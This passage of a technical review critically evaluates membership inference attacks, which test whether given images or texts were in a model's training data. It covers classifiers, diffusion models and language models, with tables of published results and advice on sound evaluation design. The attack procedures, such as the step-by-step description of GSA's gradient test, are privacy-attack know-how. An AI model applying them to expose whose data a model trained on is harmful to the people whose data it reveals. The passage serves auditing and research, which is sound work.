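$$\eta \sum_{j\neq y} p_j\, \nabla_\theta (z_y - z_j)$$

to the parameters, where $z_j$ is the logit of class $j$ and $p_j$ its probability. This is a sum of margin gradients, one for each wrong class, with weights that are never negative. The gradient norm measures how much one more step would add. ImpMIA instead tries to estimate how much each example contributes to the trained parameters.

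As training continues, the examples with the smallest margins dominate these updates. Suppose two examples have margins of 10 and 12. The model gives the wrong class a probability of about $e^{-10}$ on the first and $e^{-12}$ on the second, so the first has about 7 times as much weight. If further training doubles all the logits, the margins become 20 and 24, and the ratio rises to about 55.

For certain networks, theorists have proved where this process leads. The network must use ReLU units and be homogeneous, meaning that multiplying all its parameters by a constant multiplies its outputs by a power of that constant. If training takes very small steps and at some point classifies every training example correctly, the direction of the parameters approaches a solution of the conditions for this problem:

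$$\min_\theta \tfrac12\lVert\theta\rVert^2 \quad\text{such that every training example has a margin of at least 1.}$$

These are the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which an optimum under constraints must normally satisfy. They require that

$$\theta = \sum_i \lambda_i g_i, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0, \qquad \lambda_i = 0 \text{ if the margin is above } 1 ,$$

where $g_i$ is now the margin gradient of training example $i$. This form keeps only the closest wrong class for each example, a simplification that Golbari and colleagues adopt from earlier work. A tester with white-box access knows $\theta$ and can compute every $g_i$, so only the weights $\lambda_i$ are unknown. ImpMIA solves for them over the whole candidate pool and treats a large weight as evidence of membership.

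For a linear classifier with two classes and four parameters, $\theta = (1, 1, 0, 0)$, the margin gradient of a positive-class example is its feature vector.

| Example | Measurements | Margin | Loss-gradient norm | Weight $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.27 | 1 |
| Member B | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.27 | 1 |
| Member C | (3, 3, 1, 0) | 6 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Non-member D | (1, 2, 0, 1) | 3 | 0.12 | 0 |

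A + B is the only combination of these four lists that gives $\theta$. A gradient-norm test would rank C first, then D, and A and B last. ImpMIA identifies A and B but cannot distinguish C from D.

No other test on these parameters could detect C either, because the solution would still be (1, 1, 0, 0) without C in the training set. Without A it would be (0, 1, 0, 0), and A would lie exactly on the boundary between the classes. This is why the evidence of membership comes from examples near the boundary. But a positive weight does not prove that removing the example would change the model. If the training set contained two copies of A, the weight could be split between them, and removing one would change nothing.

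Golbari and colleagues cite neural-network evidence from Haim and colleagues (2022), who reconstructed dozens of nearly pixel-perfect training images from the parameters of two-class networks. They report that the memorised images were those near the decision boundary. Such reconstructions have worked only for training sets of up to a few thousand examples, and mostly on simple networks.

The ResNet-18 that Golbari and colleagues attack does not meet the theorem's conditions, and they offer a second argument based on weight decay. Where the gradient of the loss plus the penalty is zero, the parameters are again a weighted sum of gradients, and each member's weights are proportional to the probabilities the model still gives to the wrong classes. Members with larger remaining errors therefore get larger weights, although the gradient-norm test ranks them lower. The weight-decay argument can't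 explain why ImpMIA worked slightly better on networks trained without weight decay, with a TPR of 2.93% compared with 2.76% in the mixed CIFAR-10 pool at an FPR of 0.01%.

### How much of ImpMIA's success comes from the reconstruction?

The full method adds several steps to the theory:

1. Discard every candidate that the model misclassifies.
2. Compute the margin gradients of the remaining images and their mirror images.
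3. Split the parameters into blocks of about 150,000. In each block, find weights that make the combined gradients point in the same direction as the parameters, with penalties for negative weights and for weight on examples with large margins.
4. Combine the weights across blocks, favouring candidates whose weights are consistently high.
5. Adjust the scores to favour harder classes and examples near the boundary.

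Steps 1, 3 and 5 rely on assumptions about which examples are likely to be members or memorised, so they could in principle produce some of the result without any reconstruction. The ablations suggest they contribute little. Keeping the misclassified examples lowered the TPR in the mixed CIFAR-10 pool from 2.76% to 2.28%. The TPR stayed between 2.51% and 2.84% across the different ways of combining and adjusting the scores. Golbari and colleagues do not report a version without the penalty on large margins. However, they found that the examples closest to the boundary were more likely to be non-members, so that penalty alone is unlikely to identify members at such a low FPR.

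The next table compares the tests in the matched pools, where the attacker also knows the training recipe. The TPRs are at an FPR of 0.01%.

| Test | CIFAR-10: AUC | CIFAR-10: TPR | CIFAR-100: AUC | CIFAR-100: TPR | CINIC-10: AUC | CINIC-10: TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss-gradient norm | 0.61 | 0.01% | 0.83 | 0.01% | 0.74 | 0.00% |
| Margin-gradient norm | 0.59 | 0.00% | 0.72 | 0.04% | 0.69 | 0.01% |
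| Self-influence, adapted | 0.62 | 0.01% | 0.87 | 0.03% | 0.75 | 0.00% |
| ImpMIA | 0.71 | 1.48% | 0.90 | 9.66% | 0.82 | 3.67% |
| Online LiRA | 0.75 | 5.28% | 0.95 | 24.26% | 0.86 | 7.59% |

ImpMIA and the margin-gradient norm start from the same gradients, but ImpMIA finds up to 9.66% of members while the norm finds almost none. The useful information must therefore lie mainly in how the gradients combine to form the parameters. Self-influence also uses more information than the plain norm, but it does no better at this FPR.

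These results do not show that gradients reveal more than the loss, since LiRA finds two to four times as many members from outputs alone. LiRA also still does better in the matched pools when its reference models use the wrong training recipe, with TPRs of 2.56%, 13.86% and 5.81% on the three datasets. When the recipe is known but the pool includes outside images, the two attacks perform similarly. ImpMIA is clearly ahead only when the attacker faces outside images, an unknown recipe and an unknown share of members together. Golbari and colleagues also tuned ImpMIA under those conditions, which may have put it at a disadvantage in the matched pools.

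ImpMIA takes 12 to 16 hours on one graphics card, compared with about 48 hours to train LiRA's 256 reference models. But it needs a candidate pool that contains much of the training set, because the weighted sum cannot reproduce the parameters properly if most of the contributing examples are missing. In the mixed CIFAR-10 pool, at an FPR of 0.1%, its TPR was 6.80% when the pool contained the whole training set, 5.34% with half of it and 3.01% with a tenth, about the same as LiRA's 2.98%. A developer or the owner of a large dataset might have a suitable pool, but someone who wants to know whether a model was trained on one of their photographs would also need much of the training set.

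## Do gradient norms work on language and image-generation models?

An image classifier makes one prediction for each picture, but generative models make many predictions for each example. A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts each token from the ones before it. Its loss on a text is usually the average, over all tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct token. For a text of $T$ tokens, the last-layer gradient is

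$$\nabla_W \ell = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} (p_t - e_{y_t})\, f_t^\top ,$$

where $p_t$, $y_t$ and $f_t$ are the model's probabilities, the correct token and the features at position $t$. Each token contributes its own error vector, so the text's likelihood takes the place of confidence, and the easy examples are common or repetitive texts.

Suppose a model gives every token of a standard software licence a probability of 0.95, although it never trained on that copy. The licence's error vectors are then between 0.05 and 0.07 long. Training on a doctor's note raises the probability of its tokens from 0.3 to 0.5, but its error vectors are still at least 0.5 long. A gradient-norm test would probably rank the licence as more likely to be a member than the note.

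The norm also depends on the text's length. If the token gradients have equal norms and are at right angles to each other, the norm of their average is proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of tokens, so a 400-token text has half the norm of a 100-token text. Averaging does not shrink the loss in this way. If the members in a pool are longer than the non-members, a gradient-norm test may therefore separate them even when the loss does not.

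Diffusion models generate images by removing noise. In training, the model receives an image $x_0$ mixed with random noise $u$,

$$x_t = \sqrt{a_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-a_t}\,u ,$$

and predicts the noise. The timestep $t$, usually one of 1,000, sets how much noise there is. The loss is the squared distance between the prediction $\hat u$ and the true noise, and its gradient is $2J^\top(\hat u - u)$, where $J$ contains the gradient of each output. This is again an error vector multiplied by a matrix, although the error is now a residual, as in least squares. A simple image that the model has never seen can have a smaller error than a complicated one from its training set.

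### A gradient test on diffusion models

Pang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *White-box Membership Inference Attacks against Diffusion Models*, report almost perfect results with gradient norms. Their attack, GSA, keeps one number per layer:

1. Add noise to the candidate image at ten evenly spaced timesteps.
2. Compute the loss gradient at each timestep.
3. Take the squared norm of each layer's part of the gradient, and average it over the ten timesteps.
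4. Give the list of averages to a classifier that has learned from reference models, whose members the tester knows.

This version is GSA2. A faster version, GSA1, averages the ten losses and computes one gradient from the average. In a pilot experiment, searching for the most revealing timesteps gave a TPR of 31.1% at an FPR of 0.1%. Evenly spaced timesteps gave 30.4% in a ninth of the time, and randomly spaced ones gave 5.3%.

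The table compares both versions with a classifier that receives losses instead of gradients. The TPRs are at an FPR of 0.1%.

| Training data | Loss: AUC | Loss: TPR | GSA1: AUC | GSA1: TPR | GSA2: AUC | GSA2: TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.896 | 2.1% | 0.999 | 82.9% | 0.999 | 58.6% |
| ImageNet | 0.766 | 0.4% | 0.999 | 93.7% | 0.999 | 74.3% |
| MS COCO | 0.746 | 1.1% | 0.997 | 62.7% | 0.999 | 97.6% |

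Gradient norms can therefore identify most members at a low FPR, which they failed to do on Golbari and colleagues' classifiers. But the target models' training conditions made memorisation unusually easy. The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models each trained for 400 epochs on only 8,000 images. The CIFAR-10 model had about 114 million parameters, more than four for every pixel value in its training set. The MS COCO model, a version of the text-to-image system Imagen, trained on 30,000 captioned photographs for 600,000 steps of 64 images each, or 1,280 passes through the data.

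The attack is much less accurate on models trained for fewer steps. With reference models trained for 200,000 steps, GSA2's accuracy was 84.9% on an Imagen model trained for 400,000 steps, but 60.7% on one trained for 200,000. Altering the images during training also makes membership harder to detect. When Pang and colleagues randomly mirrored the CIFAR-10 training images, GSA1's AUC fell to 0.874 and the loss's to 0.536. RandAugment, which applies stronger random distortions, reduced GSA1's AUC to 0.518.

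The paper reports equal numbers of members and non-members but does not describe how the researchers chose the non-members. If the CIFAR-10 non-members had come from a visibly different source, their gradients should still have looked different after RandAugment, and the AUC should have stayed well above 0.5. It did not, so the original CIFAR-10 result probably reflects memorisation. The other two datasets have no similar check.

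Pang and colleagues also paired members with non-members that had the same loss to seven decimal places. In a plot of the attack classifier's internal features, the two groups still formed distinct clusters. This is evidence that the gradients contain information beyond the loss, although the paper gives no error rate for these pairs.

Using a separate norm for each layer may make the difference. If the model's error on an image halves and nothing else changes, every layer's gradient norm also halves, but the ratios between layers stay the same. A classifier given all the layer norms can use these ratios to account for how difficult an image is, which is impossible with a single norm. Pang and colleagues do not test this explanation.

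They also report that GSA beats LiRA, which had a TPR of only 0.25% with the same training and number of reference models. But there were only six reference models, and LiRA has to estimate separate distributions for every image. In earlier work on diffusion models, with 16 reference models and much longer training, LiRA reached 7.1%, and a stronger version reached 29.4%.

Other image generators can leak much less. Rossi and colleagues trained PixelCNN++, which generates an image pixel by pixel, on CIFAR-10 for 50 epochs instead of the original 5,000, then attacked it with LiRA. Even with 63 reference models, the attack was close to guessing at an FPR of 0.1%, which they attribute to the short training.

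### Separating the texts without the model

Evaluating a test on a commercial language model is harder because developers rarely publish the training data or hold back a random part of it. Researchers often use old web pages as members and pages written after the model's training as non-members. The two groups then differ in date, topic and style. This is a more severe form of the distribution shift that affected the mixed pools of images.

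A baseline that predicts membership from the examples alone measures how much these differences matter. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, built such baselines for eight published benchmarks. Some looked for dates, some trained a simple classifier on word counts, and others searched for short phrases that were much more common among members. On all eight, the baseline did better than the best published attack with access to a model.

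| Benchmark | Measure | Best published attack | Model-free baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | TPR at 5% FPR | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Temporal Wiki | AUC | 0.796 | 0.799 |
| Temporal arXiv | AUC | 0.745 | 0.753 |
| arXiv, all months against one | TPR at 1% FPR | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv, one month against the next | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| LAION-MI (images with captions) | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 8.9% |
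| Project Gutenberg books | TPR at 1% FPR | 18.8% | 55.1% |

WikiMIA's members are Wikipedia articles on events before 2017, and its non-members are articles on events after the start of 2023. Checking whether the latest date in a passage was before 2023 was enough to find 52.3% of the members at a false positive rate of 5%.

Careful matching does not always remove the differences. The Gutenberg benchmark takes both members and non-members from books first published between 1850 and 1910, but the non-members were added to the online collection later, when links in the site's standard preface ended in ".html" instead of ".htm". In LAION-MI, the non-members' captions were machine-translated into English, so they lack certain foreign letters and special spaces that some members' captions contain.

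Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid the problem in *SoK: Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs are Rushing Nowhere* by comparing arXiv papers from February 2023 with papers from March. Their best attack found only 2.5% of members at a false positive rate of 1%. Das and colleagues did slightly better by looking for words such as "speaker-dependent", which happened to be more common in February's papers.

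Das and colleagues conclude that these evaluations can't be used to tell how much a model leaks. The attacks may still detect memorisation, since a test could respond to both memorisation and dates. Beating the baseline doesn't prove that a test works, because Das and colleagues chose simple baseline methods rather than the best possible ones. They recommend using models whose developers split the data at random, such as those trained on the Pile, a large text collection with an official test set.

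### Gradient tests on language models

*Optimization and Robustness-Informed Membership Inference Attacks for LLMs* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents OR-MIA, which assumes that members have small gradients and that these change less when the text is disturbed. OR-MIA computes the gradient norm for the original text and for nine copies with increasing amounts of random noise. Because tokens are discrete, the noise is presumably added to the numerical vectors that represent them. OR-MIA then trains a support vector machine, a standard classifier, to predict membership from the ten norms.

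Song and colleagues tested OR-MIA on three Pythia models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters and two LLaMA models with 3 and 6 billion. The table gives the range of accuracies across the five models.

| Texts | Loss | Gradient norm of the original text | All ten norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 53–59% | 66–81% | 87–94% |
| HackerNews | 54–62% | 64–79% | 92–98% |
| The Pile | 51–59% | 67–78% | 95–96% |

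The paper reports no TPR at a low FPR, and its test sets are too small to measure one. According to the results table, each run used 30 texts per class, so a single false positive gives an FPR of 3.3%. Elsewhere, the paper describes training the classifier on 1,000 texts per class and testing it on 10 to 100.

More seriously, the paper does not explain where the non-members came from. Pythia's developers trained it on the Pile, so a fair comparison with the official test set is possible. But as Das and colleagues note, LLaMA's developers did not release information about its training data, so it is unclear how Song and colleagues knew which HackerNews posts were in the training set of the 6-billion-parameter LLaMA, the model on which OR-MIA had its highest accuracy, 97.9%.

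Song and colleagues report no model-free baseline, so a test without access to the model may also separate the same texts. The large gap between the gradient norm and the loss is another reason to check, since the two had almost identical AUCs on Watson and colleagues' classifiers. The gap could reflect a real advantage of gradients or a difference in text length. Comparing texts of equal length would easily rule out the latter.

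*From Unfamiliar to Familiar* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces GDS, a method that uses more of the gradient than its norm. It attaches small trainable matrices to the model, computes their gradients for one text, and summarises each gradient with eight numbers that describe its size, where its largest entries are, and how concentrated it is. A small neural network learns to predict membership from these numbers. On WikiMIA, GDS found 60% to 84% of members at an FPR of 5%, depending on the model. That is much more than the 12% to 14% found using the loss, but less than the 94.7% that Das and colleagues found using word counts.

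On BookMIA, GDS had an AUC of 0.99 on all five models, above the word-count baseline's 0.914. But the books differ in difficulty. A test based on perplexity, which increases with average loss, had AUCs of only 0.22 to 0.29 on three of the models, so members usually had higher loss than non-members. If training lowered the members' loss at all, the difference between old and new books more than cancelled the effect. A classifier trained on labelled examples can use such a difference whichever group has the higher loss, so GDS's near-perfect AUC is not good evidence of memorisation.

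In *G-Drift MIA*, Ranjan, Grover and colleagues (2026) take one training step that raises a language model's loss on a question and its answer, then compare the model's loss, outputs and internal features before and after. For a small step of size $\eta$, the loss rises by about $\eta\lVert g\rVert^2$, so the change in loss gives their classifier the gradient norm indirectly.

Ranjan and colleagues first fine-tuned the models on the members to make them memorise the answers. The non-members are questions about events after the model's original training, or questions with plausible but wrong answers. A model that learned the capital of France in its original training will assign the right answer a higher probability than a wrong one even before fine-tuning, so these members and non-members can differ in more than membership, although Ranjan and colleagues describe them as coming from the same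 distribution. Running the test on the original model would show how much of the test's success comes from this earlier learning. The test sets contain about 100 non-members, too few to measure an FPR below 1%.

### Training once or many times on the same text

In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) showed that existing attacks improved as the gap in dates between members and non-members grew. In controlled comparisons, the attacks often barely beat guessing. They did not use large numbers of reference models, so a stronger test might still have succeeded.

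Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, answered this by training more than 4,000 language models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. They trained each model on a random half of a pool of web texts, so dates and style could not reveal which texts were members. They then ran LiRA with 128 reference models.

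In the main experiments, each model trained on every text once, as is common in pre-training, the first and largest stage of a language model's training. The training sets had about 20 tokens per parameter. LiRA's AUC was between 0.547 and 0.699, with no steady trend with model size.

Even LiRA's most confident predictions were often wrong. Of the 1,000 texts with the highest scores for a 140-million-parameter model, 713 were members and 287 were not. The pool contained about 7 million members and 7 million non-members, so the TPR at this cutoff was about 0.010% and the FPR about 0.004%. That TPR is only about two and a half times what random guessing would achieve at the same FPR.

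One would expect a weak signal after a single pass. Each text affects only one training step, which it shares with the other texts in its batch, and the model then takes thousands of steps on other data. Consistent with this, Hayes and colleagues found that texts from late in training were easier to identify than earlier ones. Longer texts also tended to be easier to identify.

Repetition makes members easier to detect on average. LiRA's AUC was 0.620 for a 44-million-parameter model trained once on each text, and 0.744 for a model of the same size trained twice on half as many texts, with the same total amount of training. For a 140-million-parameter model, the AUC rose from 0.573 to 0.797 over ten epochs. But at the lowest FPRs, LiRA detected fewer members after later epochs than after earlier ones, so a rising AUC can be misleading even for a test that accounts for difficulty.

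Hayes and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit on what weaker attacks could realistically achieve. That is reasonable for attacks that use only the loss, but a gradient test uses information that LiRA does not. Their version of LiRA also reduces each text to its average loss, which discards the pattern of losses across tokens.

Rossi and colleagues showed that this pattern can matter a lot. If the losses on two tokens always rise and fall together, the second adds no evidence, but an average counts both. Their version of LiRA estimates how the token losses vary together and adjusts for it. They tested it on a small language model trained from scratch for ten epochs and on Pythia 1B, which they fine-tuned for seven. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset, often for several epochs. Each of the 10,000 test sequences was in the training data of a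 random half of the 64 models. At an FPR of 0.01%, the adjusted attack found up to 87.5 times as many members as ordinary LiRA.

A simpler version that treats each token's loss separately found more than 95% of members at the same FPR when the test sequences were random tokens, which a model can predict only by memorising them. Fine-tuned language models can therefore leak membership very reliably, at least for unusual texts repeated over several epochs. Rossi and colleagues did not test gradients, but the same models and sequences would allow a fair comparison of gradient norms and token losses.

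## How can an evaluator test whether a score is only measuring confidence?

Assigning membership at random, as in Rossi and colleagues' experiments, makes a comparison between gradient norms and losses fair, but the evaluator still has to decide which examples to compare. Saying that a score "only measures confidence" can mean two things, which need different tests. It can mean that the score reflects an example's difficulty and would be much the same if the model had never trained on that example. Or it can mean that training changes the score, but only by raising the model's confidence, in which case the evaluator might as well use the loss.

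### What to hold fixed

Training on an example raises the target model's confidence in it, and the example's difficulty lowers that confidence. Confidence affects the gradient norm through the length of the error vector. Membership and difficulty may also affect the norm independently of confidence, by changing the features or the logit gradients. If the non-members come from other datasets, difficulty is related to membership.

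Membership therefore affects the gradient norm through confidence. An evaluator who compares only members and non-members with equal confidence on the target model removes the effect of real memorisation along with that of difficulty. The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) calls this over-control bias and warns that adjusting for something the treatment (here, membership) has already changed is almost always a bad idea. The confidence of models trained without the example avoids this problem because it measures difficulty and cannot have been changed by the target model's training.

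Two hypothetical pools each contain 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members. In both, the gradient norm is small when the model's confidence is high and large when it is low. The first pool is a random split, so 80% of the images in each group are easy. The model is confident about all the easy images and about the hard members, which it has memorised, but it has low confidence on the hard non-members. In the second pool, training on an image doesn't change the model's confidence in it, so all hard images get low confidence. But the non-members come from a harder source, and only 40% of them are easy, compared with 80% of the members.

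| Pool | AUC, unmatched | AUC, matched on the target's confidence | AUC, matched on confidence without training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised hard members, random split | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| No memorisation, harder non-members | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The pool without memorisation has the higher unmatched AUC. Matching on the target's confidence gives an AUC of 0.50 for both pools, so it cannot distinguish them. In the pool with memorisation, it compares the 200 memorised members with easy non-members, because the target now has high confidence on all of them. Matching instead on the confidence a model would have without training on the image compares those 200 members with the 200 hard non-members, which gives an AUC of 1. The AUC among the easy images is 0.5, so the member-weighted average is 0.60.

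Real networks have members like these 200. Dodd and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CINIC-10 and found that the members most vulnerable to LiRA had a low loss on the target model but a high average loss on reference models trained without them. These members looked like easy non-members when judged by the target model alone.

Matching on the target's confidence can also create a difference between members and non-members. In the first pool, a fifth of the high-confidence members are hard, but none of the high-confidence non-members are. If hard images have larger features, whether or not the model trains on them, those members will have larger gradients than the non-members in their group, and the matched AUC will be 0.40. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), another textbook by Ding, describes the same problem in medicine. If a treatment saves weak patients, the treated survivors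 will include more weak people than the untreated survivors, so comparing the survivors is unfair.

Matching on difficulty requires a good estimate of difficulty. With only two or three reference models, the average confidence is noisy, so some difference in difficulty will remain within each group. Two examples can also have the same average confidence but vary by different amounts from model to model. Dodd and colleagues show, in a simplified regression setting, that part of LiRA's advantage over the loss comes from this variation, so an evaluator with enough reference models could match on it too.

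### Comparing examples within confidence bins

Matching on the target's confidence can still help answer the narrower question of whether the gradient norm contains any information that confidence does not. The evaluator sorts the candidates into bins by confidence and computes the norm's AUC in each. Rezaei and Liu used a crude version of this, splitting the candidates into those the target got right and those it got wrong.

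If the AUC is close to 0.5 in every bin, the norm probably adds little beyond confidence, although two opposite effects could cancel out. An AUC clearly above or below 0.5 means the norm contains extra information about membership in that pool. It does not mean that training changed the logit gradients, because members and non-members with equal confidence usually differ in difficulty.

Confidence bins must be narrow where most members are. In the re-evaluation of LiRA by Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues, the standard CIFAR-10 networks had an average training loss of 0.0032, which corresponds to a confidence of 99.7%. A bin from 0.99 to 1 would hold most of such a network's members, yet the size of the error vector could vary a thousandfold within it. Bins of equal width in $\phi = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, the quantity LiRA uses, avoid this problem.

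Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) made this kind of comparison with input gradients in *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models*. They wanted to know whether imperceptible changes to a non-member image's pixels could make it look like a member. Their attack repeatedly adjusts the image to raise the model's confidence in the true class. They then compared true members with the manipulated non-members in three confidence bins.

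| Confidence | Input-gradient norm, true members | Input-gradient norm, manipulated non-members |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90–0.95 | 1.09 ± 0.21 | 0.73 ± 0.18 |
| 0.95–0.98 | 0.93 ± 0.17 | 0.58 ± 0.15 |
| 0.98–0.99 | 0.82 ± 0.15 | 0.49 ± 0.14 |

If the ± values are standard deviations and the norms are roughly normal, the gap in the first bin corresponds to an AUC of about 0.90. Differences in confidence within the bins are unlikely to explain this gap. The members' norm falls by only 25% from the first bin to the last, even though the remaining probability, $1-p$, falls about fivefold, whereas the manipulated images' norms are 33% to 40% lower than the members' within the same bin.

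But we can't tell from these results whether ordinary non-members differ from members at equal confidence. The attack moves the pixels in the direction that lowers the loss, and Gao and colleagues show that a small enough step in that direction tends to shrink the input gradient. The manipulation could therefore account for the entire difference. The manipulated non-members also have smaller gradients than the members, while a membership test relies on members having the smaller gradients. A gradient-norm test would therefore rate the manipulated images as more likely to be members than the true members.

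The design is still useful. An evaluator could answer the original question by adding unaltered non-members to each bin. They could also apply the same manipulation to some members to measure how much it shrinks gradients by itself.

### Comparing the score with the loss

A simpler check is to apply a cutoff to the loss or confidence on the same examples. If the new score does no better, the evaluator has no reason to compute it for membership inference. *Frequency-Domain Membership Inference Does Not Beat Confidence Thresholding* (Zare and Shamsinejadbabaki, 2026) reports an unusually thorough version of this check.

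The score is based on the idea that a model recognises memorised images by their fine detail, so blurring an image should reduce the model's confidence faster if the image is a member. The experiment used two ResNet-18 models trained on CIFAR-10, one normally and one on only 5,000 images so that it would overfit. Each test filtered out progressively more detail from 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, and recorded the model's confidence in the class it originally predicted for each image.

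| Target model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Confidence: AUC | Frequency score: AUC | Confidence: TPR at 1% FPR | Frequency score: TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 97.2% | 91.7% | 0.537 | 0.513 | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| Overfitted | 100% | 54.9% | 0.943 | 0.735 | 2.1% | 6.5% |

The frequency score has a lower AUC than the confidence baseline on both models. Zare and Shamsinejadbabaki checked the difference with DeLong's test, which compares two AUCs measured on the same examples and allows for the correlation between them. Both scores came from the same queries, so the difference could not come from testing them on different images.

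The fine-detail idea was partly right. On the overfitted model, the gap in average confidence between members and non-members grew from 0.216 to 0.294 over the first three filtering steps. But the spread of confidences within each group grew even faster, so the gap shrank from 1.47 to 1.08 times that spread, and the AUC of the confidence fell from 0.943 to 0.789. After heavy filtering, the remaining confidence depends mostly on an image's colours, which have little to do with membership. A large difference between the average gradient norms of members and non-members is likewise weak evidence unless the evaluator also reports how much the norms overlap.

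Zare and Shamsinejadbabaki also tried to separate an image's structure from its contrast. The AUC was 0.567 when they kept the structure and took the contrast from another photograph, and 0.492 when they kept only the contrast. They conclude that the model responds to the whole image and that no single band of detail holds the membership signal.

A score that performs worse than the baseline may still contain new information. On the overfitted model, the frequency score found three times as many members as confidence did at an FPR of 1%. That FPR corresponds to only ten non-members, so the difference is uncertain, but the score may pick out a few members that confidence misses.

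An evaluator can test this by fitting one predictor of membership using confidence alone and another using confidence and the new score, then comparing them on examples not used to fit either. Zare and Shamsinejadbabaki fitted a logistic regression to all their measurements at once and got an AUC of 0.937 on the overfitted model, below the 0.943 for confidence alone. Since confidence was one of the inputs, the lower figure suggests that the regression was fitting noise. Adding a single frequency score to confidence would have been a more sensitive test.

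An evaluator should test a gradient norm the same way, but also give the predictor the example's average confidence on models that did not train on it. Otherwise, the norm might improve the prediction only because it partly reflects the example's difficulty, which reference models would measure more directly.

A score that provides no information beyond the loss may still help a developer estimate a model's overall exposure. Dodd and colleagues measured the share of non-members that a cutoff on the loss could rule out, and used it to predict LiRA's TPR at an FPR of 0.1%. Across ten image architectures and four datasets, their predictions were typically off by 3.6 percentage points. The loss cannot identify which members are exposed, but a shortage of high-loss members is a sign that the model has memorised some of its training data.

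### Scoring the same example with and without training

The most direct way to remove the effect of difficulty is to compare each example with itself. The evaluator splits a dataset randomly in half, trains one model on each half, and computes every example's gradient norm on both models. Each example is a member for one model and a non-member for the other, but its difficulty is the same for both, so the average difference in the norm is the effect of training on the example. Chance differences between two models can be large, and using more models reduces them. For example, the 256 networks that Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues trained give 128 measurements of each image from networks trained on it and 128 from networks that were not.

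This design can also separate the part of the effect that comes from confidence. For each model, the evaluator divides the gradient norm by the length of the error vector:

$$r = \frac{\lVert g\rVert}{\lVert p-e_y\rVert}, \qquad \ln\lVert g\rVert = \ln\lVert p-e_y\rVert + \ln r .$$

In the last layer, $r$ is the feature norm. Over the whole network, it measures how much the logit gradients stretch the error vector. Suppose a hard image has a gradient norm of 11.0 and an error vector of length 1.10 on models that did not train on it. On models that did, the values are 0.30 and 0.037. Training on the image has reduced the gradient norm by a factor of 37. The error vector shrank by a factor of 30, while $r$, the gradient norm divided by the error vector's length, fell from 10 to 8.1, a factor of 1.2. Confidence therefore accounts for nearly all the effect, and the evaluator can show this without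 matching on anything that training changed.

Even and colleagues point out that when one model trains on a random half of the data, each example's score also depends on which other examples are in that half, an effect known as interference. Changing only one example's membership at a time would avoid this, but it needs a separate training run for every measurement. They prove that the average effect of membership can still be estimated accurately from one model if the training algorithm is stable, meaning that a single example has little influence on the model's behaviour on other examples. The proof covers scores based on the loss, so an evaluator using gradient norms would have to assume a similar stability or check it by training more models.

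An average effect of training does not guarantee a usable test. The effect may be smaller than the variation between models, and an outsider who has only the target model has no other models to compare it with.

### Random splits and shuffled labels

In an experiment by Even and colleagues, the AUC of a loss test depended heavily on the choice of non-members. They fine-tuned the 70-million-parameter Pythia model on half of the titles of White House press statements from the Biden administration. The AUC was about 0.6 when the non-members were the other half, and above 0.95 when they were titles from the second Trump administration. Reweighting lowered the second AUC to about 0.6.

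Random splitting prevents such systematic differences, but it does not separate training's effect on confidence from its effect on the rest of the gradient, so the loss would pass this check as easily as the gradient norm.

Shuffling the membership labels afterwards shows how high an AUC can be by chance in a pool of that size. The evaluator randomly reassigns the labels among the candidates, recomputes the AUC, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. If the evaluator originally tried many scores and kept the best, each repetition should also try them all and keep the best.

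A shuffle can't detect a biased pool, because it breaks the score's link to the source of the examples along with its link to membership. With the Trump-era titles, the shuffled AUCs would cluster around 0.5, and the original AUC of 0.95 would look like overwhelming evidence. A model trained on neither group, or a baseline that uses no model, is a better check for bias.

### Two false positives or five

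An FPR of 0.01% allows two false positives among 25,000 non-members and five among 55,000, as Golbari and colleagues point out. With so few, the true FPR is uncertain. The Clopper–Pearson interval gives a range for a proportion after $k$ events in $n$ trials. Its 95% limits are

$$B(0.025;\,k,\,n-k+1) \quad\text{and}\quad B(0.975;\,k+1,\,n-k) ,$$

where $B$ is a quantile of the beta distribution. *Hyperparameters in Score-Based Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) uses this formula for the TPR, and it applies equally to the FPR.

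For five false positives among 55,000, the interval is about 0.003% to 0.021%. For two among 25,000, it is about 0.001% to 0.029%. As the FPR rises from 0.003% to 0.021%, precision falls from 97% to 84% for a test with a TPR of 1% when one candidate in ten is a member.

The TPR at an FPR of 0% depends on a single example, the non-member with the highest score. Suppose there are 25,000 members, and non-members hold places 1 and 300 in the ranking with only members between them. The TPR at 0% FPR is then zero. Removing the first non-member, perhaps a near-duplicate of a training image, would raise it to 1.2%.

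If the other scores stay the same, adding non-members can lower the TPR at 0% FPR but cannot raise it, because any of them might get a very high score. Golbari and colleagues say that pool size does not affect this TPR, but their results suggest that it can. When they enlarged the CIFAR-10 pool from 80,000 to 250,000 candidates, ImpMIA's TPR at 0% FPR fell from 1.41% to 0.54%, while its TPR at 0.01% FPR rose slightly, from 2.76% to 3.00%. The larger pool also had a different mixture of images, which may explain part of the fall.

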